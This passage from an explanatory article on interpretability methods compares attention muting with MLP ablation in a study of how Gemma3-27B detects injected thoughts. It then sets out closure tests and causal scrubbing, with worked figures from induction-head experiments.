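Muting attention can also miss most of a circuit when the important steps happen outside attention. Macar, Yang and colleagues studied how Gemma3-27B detects an injected thought in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026). When they added a concept's vector at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injected thought in 39.0 per cent of trials. It never reported one when they added nothing.

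Ablating the attention in any one of the later layers hardly changed the detection rate, but mean-ablating the MLP block in layer 45 lowered it to 24.2 per cent. When Macar and colleagues copied each part's output into a run without an added vector, only that block's output clearly raised detection.

A researcher who had muted only attention would have seen a nearly flat curve and might have concluded that detection has no particular location. The flat curve is consistent with the important processing happening within a token position, which doesn't require attention to move information between positions. But it doesn't prove that attention is irrelevant, because several attention layers could compensate for one another.

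Macar and colleagues then described that processing, using learned features that approximate what the MLP blocks compute. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nobody has added a vector. Many features earlier in the model respond to particular kinds of added vector and suppress the gates. When enough of these are active, the gates weaken and the model can report noticing something.

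Several interventions support this account. Resetting the leading gates to their values from a run without an added vector cut detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Setting the gates to their suppressed values in a run without an added vector raised detection to as much as 25.1 per cent. Ablating the earlier features roughly doubled the main gate's activity, which supports the connection between the two groups. Ablating the features that most directly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference, even though a search for features that push towards the answer would have ranked them first.

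This is much closer to a circuit than a layer effect is, because it includes parts, connections and a computation, but it is still incomplete. The gates alone produce only part of the behaviour, and there are hundreds of thousands of earlier features, so no small group of them has much effect. The most detailed tests of the connection cover only a few gates and example concepts.

### What a coarse result is good for

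Layer muting is still useful, and it saves more work in larger models. Pandey did not patch every head separately in models of 32 billion parameters or more, because one sweep would have taken over 50 GPU-hours per model. If ten of Llama-3.1-70B's 80 layers stand out under muting, the researcher can test their 640 heads instead of all 5,120. However, redundancy or opposing heads may hide a layer that should have been among the ten.

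A coarse result can also refute a proposed mechanism. Suppose someone claims that a model agrees with wrong users only because attention in layers 20 to 25 carries their opinion to the last token. A researcher can block that attention in all six layers. If the model agrees as often as before, the claim is wrong, and the researcher doesn't need to know which heads were supposed to be involved. In the introspection study, the flat attention curve counts against any account in which detection depends on one particular attention layer after the injection.

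If agreement survives when the layers are muted, the model doesn't need them for agreement. They may still contribute to it, because other layers may have made up for the loss. A researcher should therefore write down what the mechanism predicts before muting anything, since almost any result fits an account that the researcher can adjust afterwards.

### Closure tests and causal scrubbing

Two stronger checks start from a proposed circuit and try to prove it wrong. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, uses what he calls a closure test to check groups of heads that tend to focus their attention on the same prompts:

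1. Record the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the right token in the intact model.
2. Zero the proposed group of heads and record them again.
3. Do the same for five random groups of the same size.
4. Accept the group only if all three measures get worse, and by more than the random groups would lead one to expect.

Groups of attention heads from two ordinary models with about a billion parameters passed, both on repeated sequences and on natural text. A group failed in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. The heads in that group were active together more consistently than expected by chance, but zeroing them improved the model's predictions. The group would have looked like a circuit if judged only by shared activity.

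Passing this test is weaker evidence than its name suggests. In OLMo 1B, zeroing a group of five heads in the first layer raised the loss on repeated sequences from 9.47 to 11.33, slightly more than zeroing all 16 heads in that layer. Xu concludes that these five heads account for nearly all of the layer's effect on the task. But the intact model predicted the right token only 1 per cent of the time, so there was little successful copying to explain. With only five random groups for comparison, the p-value also can't fall below 1/6. And the test doesn't show how the heads connect or what they compute.

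Causal scrubbing tests those further claims. The researcher states which parts matter and which information each of them uses, then replaces everything that should make no difference:

1. Write the explanation as a diagram of parts and the inputs they depend on.
2. For each input that the explanation calls irrelevant, substitute values from another text.
3. Where the explanation says that only one property of an input matters, substitute values from a text that shares this property.
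4. Run the model with all the substitutions at once, and measure how much of its normal performance remains.

The researchers who developed the method applied it to induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. On tokens where copying a pattern is useful, the intact model had a loss of 0.160. Replacing the induction heads' output with their output on unrelated text raised this to 0.213. They scored each explanation by how much of the difference it restored:

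restored share = (0.213 − loss under scrubbing) / (0.213 − 0.160)

In the standard explanation, an induction head searches using the current token, finds its target through an earlier head's copy of the previous token, and copies the token it finds. Testing these three claims separately restored 51, 79 and 90 per cent. Testing them together restored only 35 per cent, which shows that errors that look tolerable in each claim can add up to a poor explanation of the whole.

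The researchers then let the explanation use the last three tokens and allowed for first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token, which raised the restored share to 86 per cent. A less specific version, which left several first-layer heads untouched, reached 91 per cent. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a better explanation. If an explanation treats every input as relevant, no substitutions are possible, and it would restore 100 per cent without showing anything about how the model works.

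The same reasoning gives a direct test of Pandey's account of Gemma. Suppose the user makes a false claim, and the output of the 13 heads is replaced with their output on a false claim about a different subject. If the heads pass on only whether the claim is false, the answer should not change. Replacing their output with their output on a true claim should make the model more likely to agree. If the first replacement also changes the answer, the heads pass on more than whether the claim is false.
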